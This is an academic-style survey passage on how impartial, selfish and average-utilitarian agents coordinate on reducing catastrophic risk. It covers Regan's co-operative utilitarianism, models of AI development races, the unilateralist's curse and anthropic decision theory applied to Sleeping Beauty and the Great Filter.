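| | Known limit | Limit between 30 and 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People choose individually | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| The same choices, counted as votes | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| People know that they are voting | 90.3% | 78.3% |

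Most of the improvement under a known limit came from people choosing differently once they knew the result would bind everyone, but under an uncertain limit most of it came from the median vote cancelling out the greediest choices.

Participants in this experiment could earn a bonus of at most $1, and they gave up 60 cents if they took a fair share instead of the maximum. People might vote less generously if restraint cost them a large part of their income. Balmford and colleagues also mention an experiment in which electing representatives to decide for the group reduced cooperation, so the result does not extend to every form of democracy.

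Another approach is to appoint someone to represent future people. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three had ten minutes to choose between an option that favoured themselves and one that was better for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the second option, compared with 60% of groups that included a representative of future generations. The representative could not force the others to agree, so the difference must have come from what the members wanted or thought they could justify to one another.

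## Do agents with the same impartial goal coordinate automatically?

Impartial actors have no reason to free-ride, because they count the whole benefit of a payment and not only their own share. In the ten-state example, all ten states would pay if they were total or average utilitarians, and their combined welfare would be 1,970, compared with 1,900 if they were selfish.

Game theorists call this a game of common interest, since every player ranks the outcomes in the same order. None of these states cares who pays. A total and an average utilitarian can also play such a game if the population is fixed. With 90 future populations at welfare 90, they would be opponents, because the total utilitarian would want to pay for the cut in risk and the average utilitarian would want nobody to.

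Even so, agents who want exactly the same outcome can fail to reach it.

### When each should act only if the other does

In the ten-state example, every payment helped on its own. Some measures work only if everyone takes part, such as a ban on a dangerous kind of research. In another constructed example, two states each have welfare 200 and face a 10% risk of a disaster that would halve it. A joint programme removes the risk completely if both states pay 3 units, and achieves nothing if only one does. The table shows their expected combined welfare:

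| | The other state pays | The other state does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This state pays | 394 | 377 |
| This state does not pay | 377 | 380 |

Both states prefer 394 to any other outcome. But if one state won't pay, the other does best to keep its money too, because a single payment is wasted. Total utilitarian states can therefore get stuck at 380, and average utilitarian states can get stuck in the same way, with figures half as large.

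Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, made this problem the basis of a book-length criticism of act utilitarianism, the theory that each agent should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The world is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, so both have followed the theory, but the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Regan notes that Allan Gibbard had used an essentially identical example in a 1965 article.

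Regan concludes that the best joint outcome requires every agent to follow act utilitarianism, but that this does not guarantee it. If one agent could improve an outcome by changing only their own act, that outcome would not be the best. But two agents may be able to improve an outcome together even when no agent could improve it alone.

Selfish states would face much the same problem in the two-state example. Each would get 197 if both paid and 190 if neither did, so paying together and not paying are both equilibria for them as well. What impartiality changes is how much confidence a state needs. If q is the probability that the other state will pay, a total utilitarian state should pay when

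394q + 377(1 − q) > 377q + 380(1 − q)

which holds if q is above 15%. A selfish state compares 197q + 187(1 − q) with a certain 190, and needs q to be above 30%. The impartial state is more willing to take the chance because it counts the other state's gain from success, and also the other state's loss if it pays alone.

Concern for others does not always make bad equilibria less likely or less harmful. Computer scientists study this in congestion games, such as one where drivers choose between roads that get slower as more drivers use them. They compare the total delay in equilibrium with the lowest possible total delay. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), selfish players always have an equilibrium with at most about 1.58 times the lowest total delay, but their worst equilibrium can have 2.5 times the lowest. If players give equal weight to their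 own delay and other people's, the lowest total delay is always an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium can have 3 times that delay. If players care only about others and ignore their own delay, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. These figures are limits over all possible games of this kind, and a typical game may be far from them.

### Can agents reason or talk their way out?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational agents who share a goal, and know this about each other, would choose the best combination of actions as if they had planned it. On this view, Whiff and Poof would both push. Regan agrees that pushing is the sensible choice but denies that act utilitarianism explains why. Under that theory, Whiff should respond to what Poof actually does, so if Poof doesn't push for some reason, Whiff shouldn't either.

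Another argument starts from symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and if they must do the same thing they should both push. Regan answers with a different game, in which the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Here the symmetry argument recommends that both push, for a value of 3, when they could have had 4 by acting differently. (Symmetry has more force if the agents know that their decisions are linked, but Regan assumes that neither can influence the other.)

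Changing how agents take credit for a joint result doesn't help either. The philosopher Peter Singer had suggested that each participant should count an equal share of the benefit. Regan tests this on a group of 100 people who can each do 1 unit of good alone or join a project that needs at least 60 members:

- If the project is worth 110 units and 99 people have already joined, the last person's share would be 1.1 units. They join, although the project doesn't need them, and the 1 unit of good they could have done alone is lost.
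- If the project is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined, the next person's share would be only 0.83 units. They stay out, and the group loses the 50 units that one more member would have secured.

Agents who can talk to each other could agree to push, but Regan replies that an agreement doesn't change the payoffs. If both break it, each has still done the best he could given what the other did. An agreement can, however, change what the agents expect of each other. Mackie and Singer thought that even a slight reason to expect cooperation would be enough, since each agent's expectation would strengthen the other's. Regan accepts that this might work when the agents' expectations are evenly balanced between the two outcomes. But if neither pushed the last time they played, each has a reason to expect the same again, and mutual expectations strengthen that reason too.

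In the two-state example, talking would probably work, because each state needs to be only a little over 15% confident that the other will pay. The states would need more confidence if paying alone wasted more. If each payment were 8 units instead of 3, the combined welfare would be 384 if both paid, 372 if one did and 380 if neither did, and each state would need to be at least 40% confident that the other would pay.

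A convention of keeping agreements would provide that confidence. Regan grants that act utilitarians could have such a convention and that each would have good reason to follow it once it existed. But they could all follow their theory perfectly without ever having one.

Regan's own remedy is "co-operative utilitarianism", under which an agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then does their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Whiff and Poof both reason this way, they push. If Poof won't cooperate and isn't going to push, Whiff is the only cooperator and doesn't push either. Regan calls a theory "adaptable" if the agents who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best result available to them as a group. He argues that an adaptable theory must specify how agents decide, as well as which acts they should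 choose. One critic had dismissed an earlier version of the idea as circular, because whether I am a cooperator depends on whether you are, and vice versa. Regan devotes two chapters and an appendix to showing that this circularity is harmless.

Regan's remedy still requires each agent to identify the others who are reasoning as a group. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, shows how hard that can be with a story about Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible. An advisory organisation tells him that political reform on issues such as climate change would be extremely valuable but is unlikely to succeed, because it needs many people. It advises him to earn money and donate it instead. Many of his equally altruistic classmates follow the same advice, which is partly why reform is unlikely. If they had all pursued reform, they might well have succeeded. Whether Henry should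 reason as an individual or as a member of the group depends on how the others reason, which he can't learn by reflecting on his own values.

### Averaging over different people

Whiff and Poof agreed about which outcome was best, but agents who accept the same averaging rule may disagree if each averages only over the people its own actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with an argument they credit to Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two average utilitarians act at different times.

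Agent A chooses first. A can create one person with welfare 0, who will die before B's choice has any effect (option X), or one person with welfare −1, who will live later (option Y). Agent B then creates either three people with welfare 5 (option Z) or one person with welfare 6 (option W). A's average includes everyone in the example. B's leaves out the person in X, who is already in the past. The results are:

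| Choices | Average for A | Average for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Z | 3.75 | 5 |
| X and W | 3 | 6 |
| Y and Z | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Y and W | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A chooses X, B will choose W, because 6 is more than 5. If A chooses Y, B has to count the person with welfare −1. Three people at welfare 5 then raise the average more than one person at 6, so B chooses Z. A foresees this and chooses Y, because it gives A 3.5 rather than 3. A thus makes someone's life worse than nothing in order to influence B. Both end up with 3.5, although X and Z would have given A 3.75 and B 5.

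Better communication would not fix this, because B could promise to choose Z but would do better by breaking the promise once A had chosen X. A binding agreement would fix it, as it would for selfish agents in a prisoner's dilemma. So would counting the same people. If B also counted the person in X, it would compare 3.75 with 3 and choose Z without any promise, and A would choose X.

Total utilitarians do not have this problem, because B would prefer Z's 15 units to W's 6 whether or not it counted past people. Average utilitarians in different generations who share a risk have a common goal only if they average over the same people.

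### One impartial state among selfish ones

Real groups probably contain both impartial and selfish actors. If an impartial state spends more on safety, selfish states may spend less in response, which economists call crowding out. A small example constructed for this reference shows how large this effect can be.

Two states can buy units of safety that protect both of them. Each unit costs 1. The states use the most effective measures first, so the first unit is worth 4 to each state and the next five are worth 3, 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. A selfish state is willing to buy a unit if it is worth more than 1 to itself, so two selfish states buy four units between them. Any division of the four units is an equilibrium, and we will suppose that each state buys two.

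Suppose state A becomes a total utilitarian. It now counts the benefit to both states, so it values the fifth unit at 1.2 and wants five units. State B values the fifth unit at only 0.6 and knows that A will make up any shortfall, so B stops contributing.

| | Units bought | A pays | B pays | A's net gain | B's net gain | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both selfish | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
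| A impartial, B selfish | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 16.6 |

A spends 3 units more, but the two states together spend only 1 more, because most of A's extra spending replaces safety that B would otherwise have bought.

Jones's model gives a similar result. Two equal, selfish countries each spend 8.3% of GDP on reducing the risk. If one of them counts both populations equally, it raises its spending to about 25% and the other stops spending. World spending rises to about 12.5% of GDP, still short of the 15.8% they would choose together, and the remaining risk falls only from 0.78% to 0.71%.

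A could offer to pay half the price of every unit that B orders. B would then order five, since the fifth would cost it 0.5 and bring it 0.6, and each state would pay 2.5. But B would rather refuse the offer and let A buy everything. The offer works only if A can commit to buying nothing when B refuses, which is hard when B knows that A is a total utilitarian.

An impartial state's contribution can crowd out a selfish state's only if the selfish state would otherwise have contributed. In the ten-state example, selfish states contribute nothing to begin with, so an impartial state's contribution has its full effect. When a measure needs every state to take part, one state's contribution encourages others to contribute. In the two-state programme, a selfish state that sees the other has already paid can gain 10 units by spending 3, so an impartial state that pays first and publicly gets the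 selfish state to pay too.

Research on congestion games also gives some reason for optimism about mixed groups. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers simple games in which each player chooses a single road or machine. A fraction α of the players try to minimise everyone's total delay, and the rest are selfish. Total delay in equilibrium is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the lowest possible. This limit is 1.33 with no altruists, 1.2 when half the players are altruists, and 1 when all of them are. Each additional altruist lowers the limit, unlike in the more general games described earlier.

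### Races in which each side minds who wins

Many actors fall somewhere between fully selfish and fully impartial. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied how partial concern affects safety when several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

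A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". The team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when

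s = μ/(en)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Halving enmity therefore doubles safety until it reaches the maximum. With five teams and μ equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 80% when e is 1, 60% when e is 0.5, and zero once e falls to 0.2. Teams do not have to be completely impartial to be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ equal to 1:

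| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by different amounts. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk approaches 33%, not zero, as enmity disappears. Weaker teams take fewer precautions in this equilibrium. A strong team skips some precautions too, even if it hardly minds losing, because being more careful might mean losing to a less careful team. At exactly zero enmity, all teams taking full precautions would also be an equilibrium, but the slightest enmity gives the weakest teams a reason to take fewer.

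Teams in that model choose once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and each cares only about its own profits. They race if the danger is low and hold back to let safety research catch up if it is high. In between, both are equilibria, so firms may race because each expects the other to, even if they would be better off going slowly. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

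They conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This differs from the one-shot race, where nobody could respond to a rival's choice and ignorance made teams safer.

Enmity combines two attitudes that Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates. Three AI labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going faster raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' stakes. A selfish lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. Gan then changes one thing at a time:

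| What the labs take into account | Computing power spent on capabilities | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third of the risk each adds, and the prize | 50% | 75% |
| All of the risk each adds, and the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the risk each adds, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| All of the risk, with no prize for speed (one rule for all labs) | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute numbers. Labs that fully count the harm they might do to one another still run a 33% risk, because each wants to win. The last row is not fully impartial either, since it includes only the labs' own potential losses.

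Gan also considers a lab that slows down alone. Its rivals may speed up, which is a form of crowding out, or slow down too. If the lab slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whoever wins, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, the same ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals do not react. If one lab slows all the way to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than if the rule bound every lab.

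If every lab published its findings immediately, their incentives would change even if their goals didn't. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up every lab, so each would bear the full risk it added. In Gan's model, selfish labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, so they would still race to some extent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people race for reasons other than a taste for risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices depended on how the race began, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind. A participant who feared falling behind might choose safe development if they trusted their opponent to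 do the same.

### The same goal but different estimates

Agents who care equally about everyone and don't mind who wins can still disagree about the facts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth concludes the opposite and releases the particles, which affects the whole world.

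In their model, each agent estimates the value of an initiative with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and favour neither side. Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. But it takes only one such agent for the initiative to happen, so the chance of a mistake rises quickly with the number of agents who could act:

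| Agents who could act | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

When any single agent can instead block an initiative, the same reasoning implies that they will act too rarely. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and needs ten countries to ratify it, there is an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Impartial agents may therefore try too many risky remedies that one of them can carry out alone, such as cooling the planet, and too few that need unanimous consent.

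Average utilitarians can also disagree about how well off the background population is, which a total utilitarian can ignore.

Sharing evidence should bring estimates closer together, but it takes time and may not produce agreement. It can also be dangerous if the initiative is to release information, such as the design of a pathogen. Agents who cannot communicate can still allow for the problem by asking what they should believe if everyone else has decided against acting. If initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and agents' errors are about as large as the differences between initiatives, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when two agents could act, and above 1 when four could.

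A simpler solution is to let the group decide. With five agents and a true value of −1, a majority vote lowers the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would lower it to 16%, because only that person's error would matter. In 1974, American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

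Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that such deference might have prevented much progress, since reformers and whistleblowers have often acted against their peers' judgement. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, which would have offset the tendency to act too readily. Neither reply establishes how often a lone dissenter is right. The case for deferring is strongest when the harm would be large and irreversible and many others could have acted but chose not to, since their restraint is evidence about the initiative.

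## What changes when many similar agents face the same decision?

Whiff and Poof could go wrong because each took the other's choice as fixed. Agents who know that they reason in exactly the same way don't have to do this. Suppose the ten selfish states are certain that they will all make the same decision about paying 3 units. Either all ten pay and end up with 197 each, or none pays and each expects 190. No state can expect to keep its money while the other nine pay, so each pays out of self-interest.

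These decisions are linked, meaning the agents know that their choices will match because they reason in the same way. Here the link helps selfish states because each state's payment protects the others. Links can also matter when agents are too far apart to affect one another. What an agent should then do depends on its aggregation rule, and Armstrong developed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to work out how.

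### The price of a coupon

ADT's standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. In another version, Beauty doesn't exist beforehand, and the coin determines whether a machine creates one copy of her or two, in identical rooms. Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday can also be called copies.

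Every copy that wakes can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On tails, the two copies have the same information and the same way of thinking, so they both buy or both refuse. Under ADT, each copy chooses as if it controlled both decisions and gives heads and tails their ordinary probability of one half, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be the Monday copy.

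If we treat £1 as one unit of welfare, a total utilitarian copy gains 2(1 − x) on tails, when two copies profit, and loses x on heads. Buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2

so it pays up to £2/3. A copy that averages over the copies gains only 1 − x on tails. Buying is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

so it pays up to £1/2. Both agents think tails is 50% likely, but the total utilitarian pays more because a win on tails happens twice.

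The average utilitarian's price rises if its average includes other people. With M others, the break-even price is 2(1 + M)/(4 + 3M), which is £0.57 for one other person, £0.65 for ten, and close to £2/3 for a large population. Tarsney and Thomas found the same convergence with large background populations.

Armstrong defends these prices with consistency principles. On Sunday, Beauty would want her later copies to follow the policy her values favour, and ADT assumes she can commit them to it. If nobody existed on Sunday, the copies would still face the same choices with the same consequences, and he argues that their different history shouldn't change what they do.

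### Two kinds of selfishness

Links between the copies' decisions can matter even to a selfish copy, which doesn't care what the other copy wins. Armstrong shows that the price it will pay for a bet depends on whom it counts as itself.

Call the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist. On heads only one of them does, and each is equally likely to be the one. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty identifies with whoever has her mind in the heads world, so if only Snow White exists, Snow White's loss counts as her own. A "physically" selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she loses nothing in a world that contains only Snow White. The table gives the value of buying the coupon from Beauty's point of view:

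| Outcome | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish column is the same as the average utilitarian one. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is ½ − 3x/4, which is half the total utilitarian's, so the two agents stop buying at the same price.

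The physical definition requires an agent to give weight to a world in which it doesn't exist, and Armstrong doubts that we can reason sensibly behind such a thick veil of ignorance. He also thinks that selfishness is unstable, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. Either definition could fit a civilisation. If a different species had built the only civilisation in the universe, few people would say that it was us, which favours the physical definition. But the psychological definition fits better if all we care about is that someone with our outlook exists.

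### Reaching the same prices through beliefs

A physically selfish Beauty can also reach £2/3 by changing her belief about the coin. She was certain to exist on tails and had only an even chance of existing on heads, so finding that she exists makes tails twice as likely as heads. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) generalises this step: you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might exist. Two of the three possible awakenings in the experiment follow tails, so SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. SSA leaves it at 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once.

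Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers, after the probability they give to heads. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because the coin would have landed tails in two thirds of the awakenings but only half of the experiments.

Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" illustrates a strange consequence of SIA. In this thought experiment, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the larger universe almost certain. He would bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

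Armstrong explains that in ADT, such bets depend on what the philosopher values. If the larger universe contains a trillion trillion times as many philosophers like him, a total utilitarian accepts the long odds because a win there happens a trillion trillion times. A psychologically selfish philosopher wins only once in either universe, so he bets at even odds. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, the total utilitarian and a believer in SIA would also want even odds.

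In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) defends SIA as a theory of belief. He argues that it is better than SSA and that the philosopher's confidence may be a consequence worth accepting.

The discussion of *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* offers another answer to the objection to ADT that a theory of evidence shouldn't depend on morality. Suppose that agent A guesses how a coin landed. A correct guess of heads wins A $100, while a correct guess of tails wins two other people $100 each. A's best guess depends on how much A cares about the other two, even though everyone knows which person they are. On this view, ADT is a theory of choice, and we should expect choices to depend on values.

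### Is the barrier ahead of us?

The coupon problem becomes a problem about catastrophic risk if we replace the copies with civilisations. Space near us looks lifeless, so something must make it very rare for dead matter to develop into a civilisation that lasts and spreads. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if most civilisations destroy themselves.

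Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, argues that SIA favours the possibility that the filter is ahead of us. Her simplified model has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. The filter, which only one planet gets through, may come before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third. The number of planets that reach our stage is one in each of the first two cases and three in the last. If the three positions were equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability that the filter is ahead from 1/3 to 3/5. With a realistic number of planets, that probability would be close to 1.

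Armstrong turned this argument into a choice about mitigation. Suppose that the barrier is equally likely to be past or ahead. If it is past, one civilisation faces the choice. If it is ahead, Ω civilisations do (Ω now stands for a number of civilisations). Each can pay C to make itself safe. Without the payment, a civilisation that still faces the barrier has a probability p of losing B. (Armstrong introduces p as the chance of getting through, but his formulas work only if it is the chance of failing.)

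A civilisation that considers only its own prospects, and gives the barrier an even chance of being ahead, pays if

C < Bp/2

For a total utilitarian whose decision is linked to all the others, paying costs C if the barrier is past. If it is ahead, Ω civilisations each pay C and each avoid an expected loss of Bp. The total gain is positive if Ω(Bp − C) > C, or

C < BpΩ/(Ω + 1)

With B = 100, p = 0.5 and Ω = 1,000, the first civilisation pays up to 25 and the second up to 49.95. An observer who assumed the second was selfish would infer that it was 99.9% sure the barrier was ahead, although it thinks the chance is 50%. The total utilitarian therefore looks more pessimistic than it is, as the average utilitarian did in the survival bets described earlier.

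We can work out the remaining cases as we did the coupon. For the two selfish cases, suppose that if the barrier is in the past, each of the 1,000 civilisations was equally likely to be the one that exists.

| Rule | Gain if the barrier is past | Gain if it is ahead | Most it would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarian | −C | Ω(Bp − C) | about 50 |
| Average over these civilisations | −C | Bp − C | 25 |
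| Psychologically selfish | −C | Bp − C | 25 |
| Physically selfish | −C/Ω | Bp − C | about 50 |

The average utilitarian's limit of 25 depends on two simplifications. First, B is a loss of welfare that leaves the population unchanged. If failing at the barrier also prevented future people from existing, this agent would first have to consider whether those people would raise the average. Second, the average covers only the civilisations making the choice. If it included one other civilisation of the same size, which existed in either case, the limit would rise to about 33, and with ten others it would be about 46.

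The link can at most double the sacrifice here, because the barrier already had an even chance of being ahead and no civilisation should give up more than Bp. The link matters more when that chance is small. If it were only 1%, a civilisation considering itself alone would give up to 0.5, while a linked total utilitarian would give up to about 45.

All these amounts depend on the assumed probability and on Ω. Armstrong initially accepted Grace's argument, but in *SIA won't doom you* he objected that it ignores time. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, and any inference about the filter should take into account how many civilisations could have reached our stage by now. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* reports a broader result from Grace's thesis, that SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning all imply larger future barriers than we would otherwise expect. If that is right,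 a civilisation considering itself alone should also start from a probability above 50%, and its limit would move closer to the linked total utilitarian's.

### Safety now or savings for survivors?

The total utilitarian's extra concern about the barrier doesn't make it put more resources into every measure that sounds prudent. For example, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* also applies the earlier choice between using resources now and keeping them for 20 years to the barrier. Suppose the resources are worth X now and Y later. The civilisation is certain to survive the 20 years if the barrier is past, but has a 99% chance of extinction if it is ahead.

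If the barrier is equally likely to be ahead or past, a civilisation considering only itself has a 50.5% chance of surviving to use its savings, so it saves if Y is more than about twice X. A total utilitarian's decision might instead be linked to those of 1,000 civilisations if the barrier is ahead, and to none if it is past. Using the resources now is then worth X + 1,000X, and saving them is worth Y + 10Y, since only ten of the 1,000 would be expected to survive. The total utilitarian therefore saves only if Y is more than 91 times X.

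The linked total utilitarian gives a thousand times as much weight to the case in which the danger is ahead. That favours mitigation and anything that helps people before the disaster, and counts against stores that only survivors could use. A government that started saving less for later generations could therefore still be total utilitarian, and might be spending more than ever on preventing extinction.

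### One survivor in a thousand

In a comment on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Turchin proposed an example that seems to show the same difference more simply. Of 1,000 civilisations, 999 will die out early whatever they do, and the other can survive only if it spends an enormous amount on prevention. No civilisation knows whether it is the one that can survive. Turchin suggested that a civilisation interested only in itself should enjoy the time it has left, whereas one that cares about the others should try to prevent its extinction, because if they all reason alike and give up, none will survive.

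Selfish, average-utilitarian and total-utilitarian civilisations would all make the attempt under the same condition, although Armstrong replied that the example illustrates the presumptuous philosopher, with the total utilitarian acting against what look like the objective odds. Suppose the attempt makes a civilisation worse off by C, and survival is worth B to the civilisation that achieves it. Linked total utilitarians compare one gain of B with 1,000 losses of C, so they try if B > 1,000C. A selfish civilisation compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of B with a certain loss of C, so it tries if B/1,000 > C, which is the same condition. Averaging over the 1,000 civilisations divides both sides of the total utilitarian's comparison by 1,000, so average utilitarians also try under that condition.

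The rules come apart in the coupon and barrier cases because the number of agents differs between the possibilities. In Turchin's example it is always 1,000. (In the same way, total and average utilitarians agreed about the ten states as long as the population was fixed.)

Turchin's contrast can still appear for other reasons. A selfish civilisation might count only its present members, while a total utilitarian also counts the survivor's descendants, which makes B much larger with or without links. Attitudes to risk also matter, because a lone civilisation faces a 99.9% chance of wasting its money and might refuse out of caution. If all 1,000 try, exactly one is certain to survive, so a total utilitarian who counts the whole group takes no gamble.

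### Do linked choices count?

Under causal decision theory, agents consider only what their choices cause. Beauty's decision on Monday doesn't cause her decision on Tuesday, and paying for safety here doesn't cause anyone in a distant galaxy to pay, so a causal decision theorist rejects the step that doubles the coupon's value on tails. An evidential decision theorist accepts it, because deciding to buy is strong evidence that the other copy buys too.

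What a total utilitarian Beauty pays then depends on both her theory of choice and her belief about the coin:

| | Tails is 1/2 likely (SSA) | Tails is 2/3 likely (SIA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts only her own coupon | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Counts every linked coupon | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Armstrong notes that two of these agents usually make the same decisions, so we can't tell from their choices which belief or decision theory they hold. ADT avoids the £4/5 in the last cell because it counts linked coupons but keeps the coin's probability at 50%.

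An agent who pays £4/5 seems to count the second copy twice, and others can exploit her with a pair of bets that loses her about $5 however the coin lands. On Sunday she can bet about $15 on heads at even odds. On each waking she can take a bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. She accepts every bet if she judges each one slightly favourable. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) replies that she would refuse this combination if she could commit herself on Sunday. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely, and DiGiovanni sees no mistake in acting on that belief. He adds that the objection assumes she cares about her other copies, and that it would be odd if altruism could determine what she should believe about a coin.

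Philosophers have tried to use such losing combinations of bets to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, points out that the success of these arguments depends on whether Beauty is a causal or an evidential decision theorist, and suggests that versions of the problem might help us choose between those theories instead. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects the usual assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. He finds that a strategy that is optimal over a long series of bets protects thirders, but not halfers, from guaranteed losses. This result concerns accumulating wealth, so it doesn't show how to treat separate civilisations that never pool their winnings.

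Agents who favor causal decision theory might still have reason to act as if links count. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only B, and none otherwise. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking A adds one dose. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only B, which is about nine doses better if the predictor is almost never wrong.

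Suppose you are 95% confident in causal decision theory and 5% confident in evidential decision theory, and you weigh each theory's stakes by your confidence in it. You should take both boxes, because 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 9. But if 1,000 people elsewhere face the same choice and will decide as you do, the evidential stakes rise to 9,000 doses, while the causal stakes are still one dose. An altruist should now take only B. An average utilitarian would reach the same conclusion, because dividing both stakes by the same population doesn't change their ratio. Someone who cared only about the doses in their own boxes would still take both.

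MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hedging is disputed. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, and so on without end. Their argument also requires a very large universe, because it works only if enough similar people exist.

### Agents who are only partly alike

Two exact copies can be sure they will agree, but distant civilisations are unlikely to be exact copies. For agents who differ, Armstrong relies on what he calls self-confirming links, in which both agents believe they will decide alike and acting on this belief leads them to do so. An ADT agent adopts such a link with any agent that would do the same.

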